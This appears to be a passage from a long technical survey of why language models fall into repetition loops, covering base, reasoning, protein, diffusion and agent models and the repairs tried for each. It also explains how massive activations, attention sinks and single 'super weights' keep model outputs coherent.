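Vera Zúñiga also compared Pythia-410m with a version trained on a copy of The Pile with most duplicate documents removed. The fixed-point fraction barely changed, from 0.458 to 0.427. This is only weak evidence against the data explanation, because repeated passes over the cleaned corpus put some of the repetition back. Both models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, but the cleaned corpus was smaller, so the second model's training covered it about one and a half times.

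The inflow theory did poorly here too. In 12 of the 13 models that allowed a comparison, the most common final token was in the top 10% by inflow, but common words naturally have high inflow. When Vera Zúñiga compared each token with the 50 closest to it in frequency, only one of the 13 stood out, and the median token ranked at the 32nd percentile. Results in other languages were mixed: the final token ranked at the 6th percentile in Spanish, the 16th in Korean and the 96th in Japanese.

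The models' short context is a more serious limit, because most of the fixed points disappear with a 16-token window. A short prompt can change the result just as much. In *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), Vera Zúñiga placed the same nine-token fragment of a table of contents before every two-token context.

| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-1B-Base | 0.214 | 0.979 |
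| Minerva-3B-base | 0.328 | 1.000 |
| Pythia-410m, deduplicated | 0.427 | 0.016 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 0.510 | 0.000 |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 0.562 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.573 | 0.005 |

The prompt turned two models into near-perfect funnels and nearly eliminated the fixed points of the other four. A different fragment from the same source raised Qwen1.5-1.8B to 0.979, so the direction of the effect depends on the combination of prompt and model. Five simpler rules, such as a consistent difference between prose and markup, failed once Vera Zúñiga added more models or texts. By contrast, extra training raised one model's score on an instruction-following test by 60.5 points but did not change its class.

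Pythia loses its funnel under this prompt, so the contrast with GPT-Neo may exist only when there is almost no context. The sentence-length loops that Pythia produces after ordinary openings must depend on something the census does not measure. The closest evidence of a connection is from the ring experiment, where a model repeatedly replaces tokens based on their neighbours. Across 26 models, Vera Zúñiga found that repetition under greedy decoding had a moderate correlation (0.55) with the temperature at which the number of different tokens left in the ring crossed a threshold, although the number at a fixed temperature did not predict repetition.

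### Stronger models repeat less and invent more

The Pythia models share their training text, so a difference between sizes has to come from something else. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) used them to study what models do when they run out of knowledge. The researchers wrote 95 list questions with no more than 15 correct answers each and prompted models to give up to 25. For example, they asked for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. After naming those, a model can stop, repeat itself or invent more. They labelled each answer as correct, repeated or hallucinated, meaning new but false.

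Under greedy decoding, small Pythia models mostly repeated earlier answers. Larger ones gave more correct answers but also more hallucinated ones. When the prompt no longer asked for 25 items, repeated answers still fell from 16.4 per question in smaller models to 9.7 in larger ones, while hallucinated answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Longer training had a similar effect. Pythia-6.9B mainly repeated itself after training on 2 to 4 billion tokens and hallucinated more as training continued. Training to follow instructions also shifted models from repetition to hallucination, although Llama 3 70B often stopped early or changed the subject instead.

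Ivgi and colleagues place a third behaviour, which they call degenerate text, between the two. The model keeps a pattern but changes details, as in a list of nearly identical web addresses. The evidence for this behaviour is weaker because their measure, the share of distinct tokens in a biography, cannot distinguish it from exact repetition, which also lowers the share. The share was typically between 0.7 and 0.8 in Wikipedia articles but fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens in the weaker models' biographies.

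Within a single answer, the order is reversed. Pythia-12B usually listed correct items first, then hallucinated ones, then repeats. Ivgi and colleagues found this order far more often than chance would predict, but their labeling rules account for part of it. Only the first mention of an item can count as correct or hallucinated, so a list can never begin with a repeat, and the model has more items to repeat as the list grows. These rules do not bias the shift from correct to hallucinated items.

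Their results favour uncertainty as the start of many loops, and suggest how the probabilities inside such a loop could still be high. Once an uncertain model falls back on repetition, the repetition may itself raise the scores of the repeated tokens, so the output probabilities would no longer show the uncertainty.

Other results support part of the proposed order. Li and colleagues found that repetition in the OPT family fell sharply with size up to 6.7 billion parameters but little after that, and the 66-billion-parameter model was still very repetitive. Mahaut and Franzon's 2025 loop rates for Pythia level off in the same way. The Qwen team reported in 2026 that Qwen3 only occasionally fell into endless repetition, which fits the idea that better-trained models loop less. None of these tests checked whether hallucinations had replaced the loops. But when Ivgi and colleagues kept the model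 fixed and raised the decoding temperature, Pythia-12B repeated fewer answers, hallucinated more and gave fewer correct answers.

Training data still matters for larger models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two sets of instructions. After training on Alpaca, in which 5.5% of word pairs were repeats, the share of repeated pairs in the model's output fell from 47.8% to 15.1%. After training on a set built from Wikipedia, in which 10.3% were repeats, it rose to 54.1%. The two sets differ in more than repetition, but the result makes it unlikely that training on just any set of instructions prevents loops.

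### Loops in protein and diffusion models

Protein language models repeat themselves too, although Fu and colleagues attributed repetition to human language. Biologists write a protein, which is a chain of amino acids, as a string in a 20-letter alphabet. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared natural proteins with the output of two models. ProtGPT2 writes from left to right and tends to repeat short patterns such as AGAGAG. ESM-3 learned to fill in hidden letters using the letters on both sides, and it tends to produce long runs of a single letter, such as AAAAAA. Loops can therefore occur without left-to-right generation, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the order of writing may not be what determines the kind of loop.

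The training data could still be a cause, because natural proteins contain many repeated segments. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin et al., 2026) found that ESM-3 has learned to use them. When one letter was missing from a segment that appeared twice, the model filled it in correctly 99% of the time, or 79% if the two copies had diverged through mutation. Attention heads much like the induction heads of text models found the matching position in the other copy and promoted its letter. Neurons that are active in repeated segments worked against the copying, whereas in text models such neurons usually promote loops. The paper studied how ESM-3 completes natural repeats, so it remains open whether these heads also cause the model's runaway runs.

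Repetitive protein chains often fail to fold into a stable shape. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues looked for a steering direction by comparing hidden states for repetitive and varied proteins that were about equally likely to fold. Adding this direction to ProtGPT2's hidden states raised the diversity score of its proteins from 0.73 to 0.85 and their predicted foldability from 0.62 to 0.71. Raising the sampling temperature increased diversity less and slightly reduced foldability. As in text models, repetition corresponds at least partly to a direction in the hidden states.

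Continuous diffusion language models start with random vectors at every position, refine them all together over many steps, and choose tokens only at the end, so no token can prompt its own repetition. Yet Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* that 90% of texts from one such model, ELF-B, were more repetitive than nearly all of a set of human news articles.

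They traced the repetition to self-conditioning, a technique that feeds the model's current guess at the finished text into the next refinement step. Repetition increased steadily as they strengthened this feedback, and a model trained without it produced almost no repetition. When they froze the other inputs and applied the update repeatedly, the average guess came close to a fixed point in vector space, unlike the repeating tokens in the census.

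Near such a point, the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor at each step, but the factor differs by direction. If it is 0.9 in one direction and 0.5 in another, 35% of the first component remains after ten steps and only 0.1% of the second, so the guess soon approaches the point almost entirely along the slow direction. In ELF, texts whose guesses lay further along this direction were more repetitive. The calculation holds only near the fixed point and simplifies the feedback, so the researchers also tested the direction experimentally. They estimated it from repetitive and varied outputs, then subtracted it from the guess at each step. The average share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 7.3% to 4.5%, while a score for grammatical quality hardly changed.

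The repetition in ELF is much milder than a greedy loop, and about three quarters of its texts still exceeded the human threshold after the correction. But the cause is clearer than in most text models, because the researchers could turn the feedback off. They couldn't do this with an ordinary language model, which must read its own earlier words to continue a text.

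## Reasoning models that repeat themselves

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, in which it tries an approach, checks it and often starts again. Chat models had been looping less as they became larger and better trained, but heavy looping returned with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for high-school students. They drew 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times.

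| Model | Answers that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 45% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

All nine models looped less as the temperature rose, and within each family the larger models looped less. The last three rows are the most informative because developers distilled the OpenThinker3 models from QwQ-32B, training these smaller students on text written by the stronger teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop in 4% of answers, so most of the 1.5-billion-parameter student's looping must come from what it failed to learn.

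Harder problems also caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its answers to the hardest third of the problems and 13% of those to the easiest third. The Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easier problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

### A hard step forward and an easy step back

To study how imperfect learning leads to loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers to walk through a graph. A start node leads to a root, and five separate paths lead from the root to five end points, one of which is the goal. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections and must write a walk to the goal. In the training walks, each move goes one node closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. This crudely imitates a chain of thought that sometimes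 backtracks.

The only hard choice is at the root, where the model must work out which of the five paths ends at the goal. Every other node has a single way forward. Ordinary next-token training fails to teach the model to choose the right path when the paths are long. Going back to the root is easy, because the model only has to copy the root's name.

Suppose that the training data take the easy step with probability p and the correct hard step otherwise, and that the learner cannot tell which of n hard steps is correct. If it gives the easy step a probability of q₀ and the hard steps q₁ to qₙ, training minimises

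loss = −p log q₀ − (1 − p) × (average of log q₁, ..., log qₙ)

At the minimum, the easy step has probability q₀ = p, and the remaining 1 − p is split equally among the n hard steps. The easy step therefore ranks first whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p. If p is 0.3, this happens with three or more indistinguishable hard steps.

In the graph with five paths, the probability of going back is 0.30 and the probability of taking each path is 0.14. The training walks go forward more than twice as often as they go back, but greedy decoding always goes back because it is the single most likely step. Changing the temperature raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results.

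| Temperature | Going back | Each path | Average visits to the root before leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.0005 | 409 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | never leaves |

This calculation assumes that every visit to the root is alike, but a transformer can use the whole walk so far. At temperature 0.2, the trained model went back from the root 6.2 times on average, compared with about 9 in the calculation. Some of its greedy walks also escaped eventually, although only 5.5% reached the goal, fewer than the 20% that a random choice of path would achieve. (These figures come from a corrected version of the study, for which the researchers retrained their graph models after fixing a data-padding error.)

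When the paths were shorter, the same 12-layer model learned the right choice at the root and never looped under greedy decoding. In a version of this easier task with more node names, the 12-layer model still did not loop, but a two-layer model went back about 10 times per walk and a one-layer model about 53 times. Too little capacity can therefore make a step hard to learn, which may explain why smaller reasoning models loop more.

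Self-reinforcement, which also occurs in Pythia, makes such loops worse. When one in a thousand training examples was a walk that only looped, the average number of returns at temperature 0.2 rose from 6.2 to 33.5.

Pipis and colleagues call the preference for the easy step "risk aversion" and found something similar in a real answer. An AIME problem pairs up twelve letters, sorts each pair into a two-letter word, and asks for the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, counted the pairings correctly, then kept restating that a word is its two letters in alphabetical order. When the researchers restarted the student and its teacher from just before the final loop, all five of the student's greedy continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. They also drew 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check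 them for a useful insight. It found one in 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. These results fit the theory, but a real chain of thought has too many possible next steps to list their probabilities, as researchers can for the graph.

### Errors that persist from visit to visit

Loops can also arise when no step is hard. In a second version of the task, the training walks choose among the five paths at random, follow the chosen one to its end, and return to the start if the goal is not there. Each path should therefore have a probability of 0.2. Suppose a trained model instead gives one path 0.22 and the others 0.195 each. If those probabilities stay the same, greedy decoding takes the most probable path on every visit and never reaches the goal if that path is wrong. Sampling at temperature 1 would choose that path ten times in a row only about once in four million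 tries.

Pipis and colleagues found that the errors tend to persist. On consecutive visits to the root, the top-ranked option was the same 80% of the time, and the second-ranked option was the same 60% of the time. Self-reinforcement could explain the first figure, since the model has just taken the top-ranked option, but greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked one. Greedy walks visited their most frequent path 11.8 times on average, and 44% reached the goal. At the higher temperatures tested, the figures were about 2.1 visits and 99%.

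The looping also comes partly from the training walks. Even a model that had learned all five probabilities exactly would produce a tie, and it would loop if the software always broke ties the same way. Making already visited paths slightly less likely in the walks (by 0.1) let greedy decoding reach the goal every time without revisiting a path.

The corresponding real example is a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B made an error that implied a last digit of 0, noticed the contradiction, started again and made the same error several more times. When resumed from the first contradiction at temperature 0.7, the teacher recovered in all 50 samples and the student in 19. This gap is larger than in the graph task, so the step was probably also hard for the student.

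The student eventually got past this contradiction, then fell into another loop while listing sums. This time, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations looped too. In a larger test, *Mismatch Matters* (2026) cut students' answers 200 tokens after repetition had begun and had a Qwen3-8B teacher continue them. Under greedy decoding, the teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases. This is a problem for on-policy distillation, which uses the teacher's probabilities to correct the student on text the student writes, because the teacher usually gives a high probability to the next repetition once the student is looping.

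### What a higher temperature hides

Developers usually recommend running reasoning models at a moderate temperature to avoid loops. The graph task shows why this only partly helps. In a variant of the first task, the training walks take the correct path from the root with probability 0.5, take one of the wrong paths with probability 0.2, and go back with probability 0.3. A model that cannot distinguish the paths gives each a probability of 0.14. Temperature 1 reproduces these learned probabilities, so the model no longer goes back every time, but it takes the correct path with probability 0.14 instead of 0.5.

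Raising the temperature reduces looping, but the outputs can remain longer than necessary. At temperature 1, the trained model's walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Only 72% reached the goal within the token limit, while a perfect learner would almost always reach it. Where the model's errors were small, as in the task with five equally likely paths, raising the temperature was a nearly complete remedy, and the model averaged 29.6 steps compared with 29.9 for a perfect learner. The OpenThinker3 students resemble the first case, since they still wrote longer answers than their teacher at temperatures where loops had mostly disappeared.

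Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) also supports this. The company trained two reasoning models to stop looping and compared their scores across temperatures before and after. Before this training, scores rose with temperature as loops became rarer. Afterwards, scores were highest near greedy decoding and fell as the temperature approached 1. In these two models, at least, the apparent benefit of randomness had come from avoiding loops.

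In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) report loop rates for more models on LoopBench, a set of 700 problems they designed to provoke loops. Some problems require hundreds of decimal places, and others are long puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks.

| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92% | 62% | 19% |
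| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 67% | 50% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 29% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37% | 27% | 15% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53% | 41% | 48% |

The rise for Phi-4-reasoning at temperature 1 came from loops of digits, while its loops of sentences kept falling. The digit counts are not fully reliable. One sample problem is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which the benchmark would count as a loop because it contains more than 500 repeated digits.

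Duan and colleagues dispute the link between size and looping because they found no significant correlation across their models. Both findings can be right, since the trend depends on the model family. On LoopBench, looping also falls with size among the R1-Distill-Qwen models, which share a teacher, but not among the Qwen3 models, and differences between families are larger than either trend. Distillation does not always increase looping. A Qwen3-8B model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 looped about half as often as the original Qwen3-8B at temperature 0.6.

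### Loops of steps and loops of tokens

A model that loops through reasoning steps returns to the same idea in new words rather than repeating identical tokens, so an exact-match detector may miss the loop. Reasoning models are especially prone to loops of whole sentences. At temperature 0.6, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B fell into one on 37% of LoopBench problems, whereas Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size and lineage, never did. The two models fell into digit loops about equally often. Pipis and colleagues suggest that reasoning models loop more because their training text contains a lot of restating and backtracking.

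A model that cycles through the same reasoning steps in different words can end up repeating the same tokens. Duan and colleagues averaged the final-layer hidden states of each sentence and sorted the averages into 200 clusters. In the looping answers they plotted, the sequence of clusters began to cycle while the wording still varied, and exact repetition followed. One of these clusters contained "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem."

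Other reasoning loops never settle into exact repetition. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, such as every episode of *The Wire*. The 31-billion-parameter model looped in five of eight attempts with reasoning turned on and in none with it turned off. With a larger token budget, it could generate thousands of tokens about a single episode title, correcting itself, writing that it was looping and starting over.

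Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, can loop for different reasons than models that repeat text. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counted a loop whenever an agent repeated an earlier tool call and got the same result. The researchers copied 300 partly completed tasks and deleted the record of the latest call from half of the copies. Qwen3-8B repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and 48.8% when it was missing. In *LoopGuard*, hiding earlier text had the opposite effect and ended most token loops. An agent may repeat a step because it has no record of taking it, while a token loop depends on the earlier copies. Missing records don't explain every agent loop, since Qwen3-8B still looped in 29% of tasks with its full history available. That figure rose to 57% when the software replaced older steps with summaries, as it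 often must in long tasks.

Loops often accompany failure. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the tasks in which it looped and 12% of the others. Difficult tasks may cause both the loops and the failures, so this comparison does not show how many failures the loops caused.

### Repairs

Training a model to imitate good reasoning does little to prevent loops. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (2026) reports that a small model's loop rate was 15.7% before fine-tuning on reasoning examples and 15.0% afterwards. The rate fell to 4.3% after the company trained the model to prefer good answers to its own looping ones, and to 0.4% after reinforcement learning with a penalty for repetition. Reinforcement learning does not always help. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which was trained with a little reinforcement learning, looped about as often as Phi-4-reasoning.

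An easier remedy is a repetition penalty during decoding, which lowers the scores of tokens already used. It also suppresses repetition that the text needs. With a strong penalty, a small Gemma 4 model changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus" and filled its code with invented commands.

Liquid AI's later method trains the model only at the point where a loop begins. The company generates looping answers, finds the first token of the first repeat, and trains the model to prefer up to 20 plausible alternatives at that position. In one model, "Wait" began only 2.6% of the loops, while "the" began 11.4%. The method reduced looping in Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of six Arabic-centred models, with between 0.9 and 375 billion parameters, whose training all included this method.

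Lazaridis and colleagues tested the method independently on Qwen3.5-4B. Of 400 answers to prompts likely to cause loops, 181 looped before the repair and none did afterwards, but 113 of those 181 still ran to the token limit. Training for longer brought some loops back and sharply reduced six of seven ability scores, and the method gave no net improvement on one Gemma 4 model. Their own method edits a few neurons or other components directly. On new prompts and random seeds, it reduced loops across four Gemma 4 models from 46 to 12 in 384 attempts. After these edits, many of the two larger models' failures at longer token budgets were endless self-correction.

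Chen and colleagues trained agents to prefer the step that eventually broke a loop over the step that had been repeated. For Qwen3-8B, the share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%, as its share of tasks with a loop fell from 38.5% to 12.9%. Removing a loop gives a model another chance to find the step it was missing, but the smaller model usually still did not find it.

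## Damage to a few weights or activations: massive activations and the collapse they cause

Repetition loops occur even in models with intact weights. Damaging weights can also break a model's output, but the effect depends greatly on which weights are damaged. Some models still work after losing thousands of large weights, but setting one particular weight to zero makes them collapse. That weight helps produce a few enormous values in the hidden states that the rest of the network depends on.

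### A few enormous numbers

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They counted an activation as massive if its size exceeded 100 and was at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A short sentence produces about 40,000 values at a middle layer of this model, and at most four of them are massive.

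In Llama 2 7B, massive activations always appear in the same two of the model's 4,096 dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or newline. They appear abruptly in layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30 and then shrink. In Llama 2 13B, they occur only at the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur at some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

The size of massive activations hardly depends on the text. Across 100 texts, the largest activation averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. To find out what these values do, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation continue. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five tests, where random guessing would score about 40%.

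| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B perplexity | Llama 2 7B accuracy | Llama 2 13B perplexity | Llama 2 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |

Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero had no effect. The models therefore depend on the massive activations being large, but these activations do not store information about the particular text. They work like biases, which are constants that a network adds regardless of its input.

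Later models also have massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed each token in the vocabulary at the start of a text. In that position, 99.65% of tokens produced massive activations in Llama 2 7B, and 99.93% did in the newer Qwen3 8B. Few of them did so later in a text, so a token's position matters far more than which token it is.

### Where unused attention goes

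An attention head's weights must sum to one, so the head has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, such as when there is nothing for an induction head to copy. In trained models, much of this attention goes to the first token, which every later position can attend to. A token that receives far more attention than its content warrants is called an attention sink.

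A sink is useful if its value vector is short. Suppose all the value vectors point the same way, with length 1 for ordinary tokens and 0.01 for the sink. A head that puts 95% of its attention on the sink then has an output of length about 0.06. Without the sink, the head's output would have length 1, whether or not that output was relevant.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work by Xiao and colleagues that linked sinks to fluent text, and work by Gu and colleagues that described sinks as a store for surplus attention. Models of up to 1 billion parameters develop no sinks when their attention weights need not sum to one, which supports the surplus-attention explanation.

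*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* proposes that sinks and massive activations jointly limit how much information attention mixes between positions. Too much mixing over many layers would make the hidden states of different tokens increasingly alike. The two explanations are compatible, since a head that attends to a sink mixes in little from other tokens.

### From one weight to an attention sink

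The first token can attend only to itself. Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that the attention step therefore applies the same linear transformation to it in every text, which moves almost any first token towards the same direction. Yona and colleagues found that after Llama 2's first attention layer, a single neuron perfectly separates first tokens from later ones.

An early MLP then amplifies whatever lies along this direction. In Llama models, an MLP computes two projections of its input, multiplies them entry by entry and passes the result through a third matrix, the down-projection. For the few dimensions that hold massive activations, the two projections respond to nearly the same direction, so the output depends on a square:

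output ≈ λ × (s · h)²

h is the normalised hidden state, s is the direction, and λ is a gain that is very large for these dimensions. If h has ten times the usual component along s, the output is a hundred times larger. Ordinary tokens have almost no component along s, so the same MLP doesn't produce massive activations for them.

The gain is large partly because the down-projection contains a few unusually large weights. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "super weight" for one whose removal wrecks the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues locate it by looking for a spike in both the input and the output of a down-projection. In the first-generation Llama-7B, the super weight connects entry 7003 of the MLP's expanded vector to dimension 3968 of the hidden state. The massive activation is approximately this weight multiplied by the large value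 in entry 7003.

The residual stream then carries the massive activation through the network. Later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller, until one or a few blocks near the end add a large value of the opposite sign and cancel it.

In between, normalisation turns the first token's hidden state into almost the same vector whichever word starts the text. In Llama 2 7B, normalisation scales each hidden state to a length of 64. If the first token has values of 2,622 and 1,547 in its two special dimensions and 0.2 everywhere else, scaling turns them into about 55, 33 and 0.004. In an ordinary token with 0.2 in every dimension, each value would become 1.

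Because that vector is nearly constant, the key that each head computes from it is nearly constant too. In many heads, queries from other tokens match this key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens, so the first token receives most of the attention.

This also explains why enlarging the super weight does little harm. When Yu and colleagues multiplied it by factors of up to 3, accuracy changed only slightly, and at some settings it improved. The massive activation already makes up nearly all of the normalised vector, so increasing it further barely changes the key.

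### Removing the super weight

Yu and colleagues set Llama-7B's super weight to zero. As a control, they kept the super weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger.

| Condition | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
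| Super weight removed, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

A perplexity of 5.67 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 6. Removing one weight lowered this to about 1 in 1,200.

Removing the weight reduced the massive activation by 75%. According to the mechanism above, a first token without its massive activation has a less distinctive key and attracts less attention. More attention then goes to ordinary tokens, and heads add material to the residual stream that they would normally leave out.

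The massive activation accounts for only part of the damage, as the last row of the table shows. Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the massive activation where it first appears, which recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. This figure may be too high. With the activation restored, the scores on two of the seven tests match the undamaged model's to the last digit, while the other five remain far lower, which suggests a copying error. On those five tests, the recovery was 31%. The super weight acts on the same dimension at every position, so some of the remaining damage may come through other tokens.

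The damaged model's output was mostly nonsense. The intact model completed the prompt "My favorite condiment is" with "mustard", while the damaged one produced a string of punctuation marks, Greek letters and a Chinese character. Across 500 prompts, the average probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of the full stop rose fivefold and that of the comma tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight the top token was "the", at 9.0%.

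Yu and colleagues say that almost all probability shifts to stopwords, which are very common words with little content. The winter example suggests a less complete shift, since the leading stopword, "the", has only 9% of the probability. This would explain how the same damage can favour "the" and still produce strings of symbols. Greedy decoding would pick "the" here, but sampling from such a flat distribution would often pick something rare.

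### Why common words gain probability

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, offer a possible reason for the rise of common words. They studied dimensions of the last layer that have extreme values for most inputs. Pythia-12b has 36 such dimensions out of 5,120. They differ from massive activations, which occur at only a few tokens and have mostly disappeared by the last layer.

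They had the model predict the next token for 50,000 passages. When they kept only those 36 dimensions and set the rest to zero, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, and 15,272 of its predictions were "the". When they removed the 36 dimensions instead, it predicted 11,116 different tokens, compared with 7,504 for the unaltered model, and it predicted common words less often. Llama 3 8B behaved similarly, defaulting most often to "in" and the comma. Three of the eight models showed no clear effect.

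These dimensions push the model towards common words, and the other dimensions have to outweigh them whenever a rarer word fits. For common tokens in Pythia-12b, the 36 dimensions contributed about as much to the score as the remaining 5,084. If removing the super weight mainly damages the part of the hidden state that depends on the context, less would counteract the push towards common words. This explanation combines two separate experiments and has not been established. It could be tested directly by removing the super weight and these dimensions together and checking whether common words still become more likely.

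### How general the super weight is

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal on five models, using published locations for one to six super weights in each. All five collapsed. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951 and Phi-3-mini's from 9 to 3,543, while the perplexities of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B became infinite. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 10 to 42,024, but it still answered 60.5% of questions correctly on a science test, down from 73.3%. The test only requires a model to rank four answers, so a model that can no longer write may still score well.

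They then removed the two largest weights from each of five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 9B, found no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon does not apply to all models. However, they chose these weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues located super weights through activation spikes and reported that the super weight need not be the largest. The result shows that size is a poor way to find a super weight, but these five models may still have super weights.

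Smaller changes to these weights can also be harmful. Subramanian and colleagues trained OLMo-1B further while allowing only 100 super weights to change, and its accuracy on the science test fell from 60.7% to 25.3%, which is no better than guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix, accuracy rose to 64.2%, though they ran this control only once.

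A similar concentration occurs in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are crucial to the model.

### Damage spread over many weights

Removing a large part of a network can do less harm than removing one super weight. *PIP* (2025) describes a method meant to keep a model's most important layers and remove the others. In OPT-1.3B, perplexity rose from 16.9 to 20.4 when the method removed 12.5% of the model, to 38.7 at 20.8% and to 98.9 at 29.2%. The last figure is about six times the original, while removing one weight from Llama-7B increased perplexity more than 200-fold. The models differ, but OPT's perplexity rose gradually, with no sign that removing any single part caused a collapse.

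Moderate pruning causes loops more often than nonsense. *FOCUS & RePAIR* pruned a Llama model by deleting either whole blocks (depth pruning) or parts within each block (width pruning), then fine-tuned the pruned models on the Alpaca instructions to restore their abilities. The models continued 50-token openings from Wikipedia for 200 tokens. The table gives the share of outputs that were mostly repeated segments.

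| Decoding rule | Original model | After width pruning | After depth pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 26.6% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.9 | 5.9% | 12.4% | 15.4% |

One output repeated "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place." Such loops can become common while perplexity and test accuracy barely change, because both are computed on text that people wrote, where the model never encounters its own repetitions. The fine-tuning probably didn't cause the increase, since Li and colleagues found that training on Alpaca made Llama 2 7B less repetitive.

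The researchers suggest that pruning makes loops both easier to enter and harder to leave. A smaller network cannot reproduce the original's probabilities exactly, so some probability goes to tokens that the original would have avoided, and these can lead into a loop. Pruning can also turn a near-tie between several good continuations into a clear preference for one. Under top-p sampling, the probability of continuing a loop at a given step is

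continuing = loop tokens / (loop tokens + alternatives)

where both terms are total probabilities among the tokens that sampling keeps. If tokens that continue the loop have a total of 0.60 and the alternatives 0.30, the result is 0.67. If pruning shifts these totals to 0.87 and 0.03, it rises to 0.97, and the chance that the loop lasts 20 steps rises from 0.03% to 51%.

Small changes at the start of a loop can often prevent it. One experiment on the unpruned model replaced the first two tokens of each loop with other highly ranked candidates and regenerated the rest. Under greedy decoding, the share of repetitive outputs fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. Under sampling, it fell from 5.9% to 0.7%, but drawing a new continuation would also have avoided many of those loops.

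Low-precision storage changes almost every weight a little. The usual method divides the range between the smallest and largest values into equal steps and rounds each value to the nearest one. With 8 bits, the formula that Yu and colleagues give for the step is

step = (largest value − smallest value) / 127

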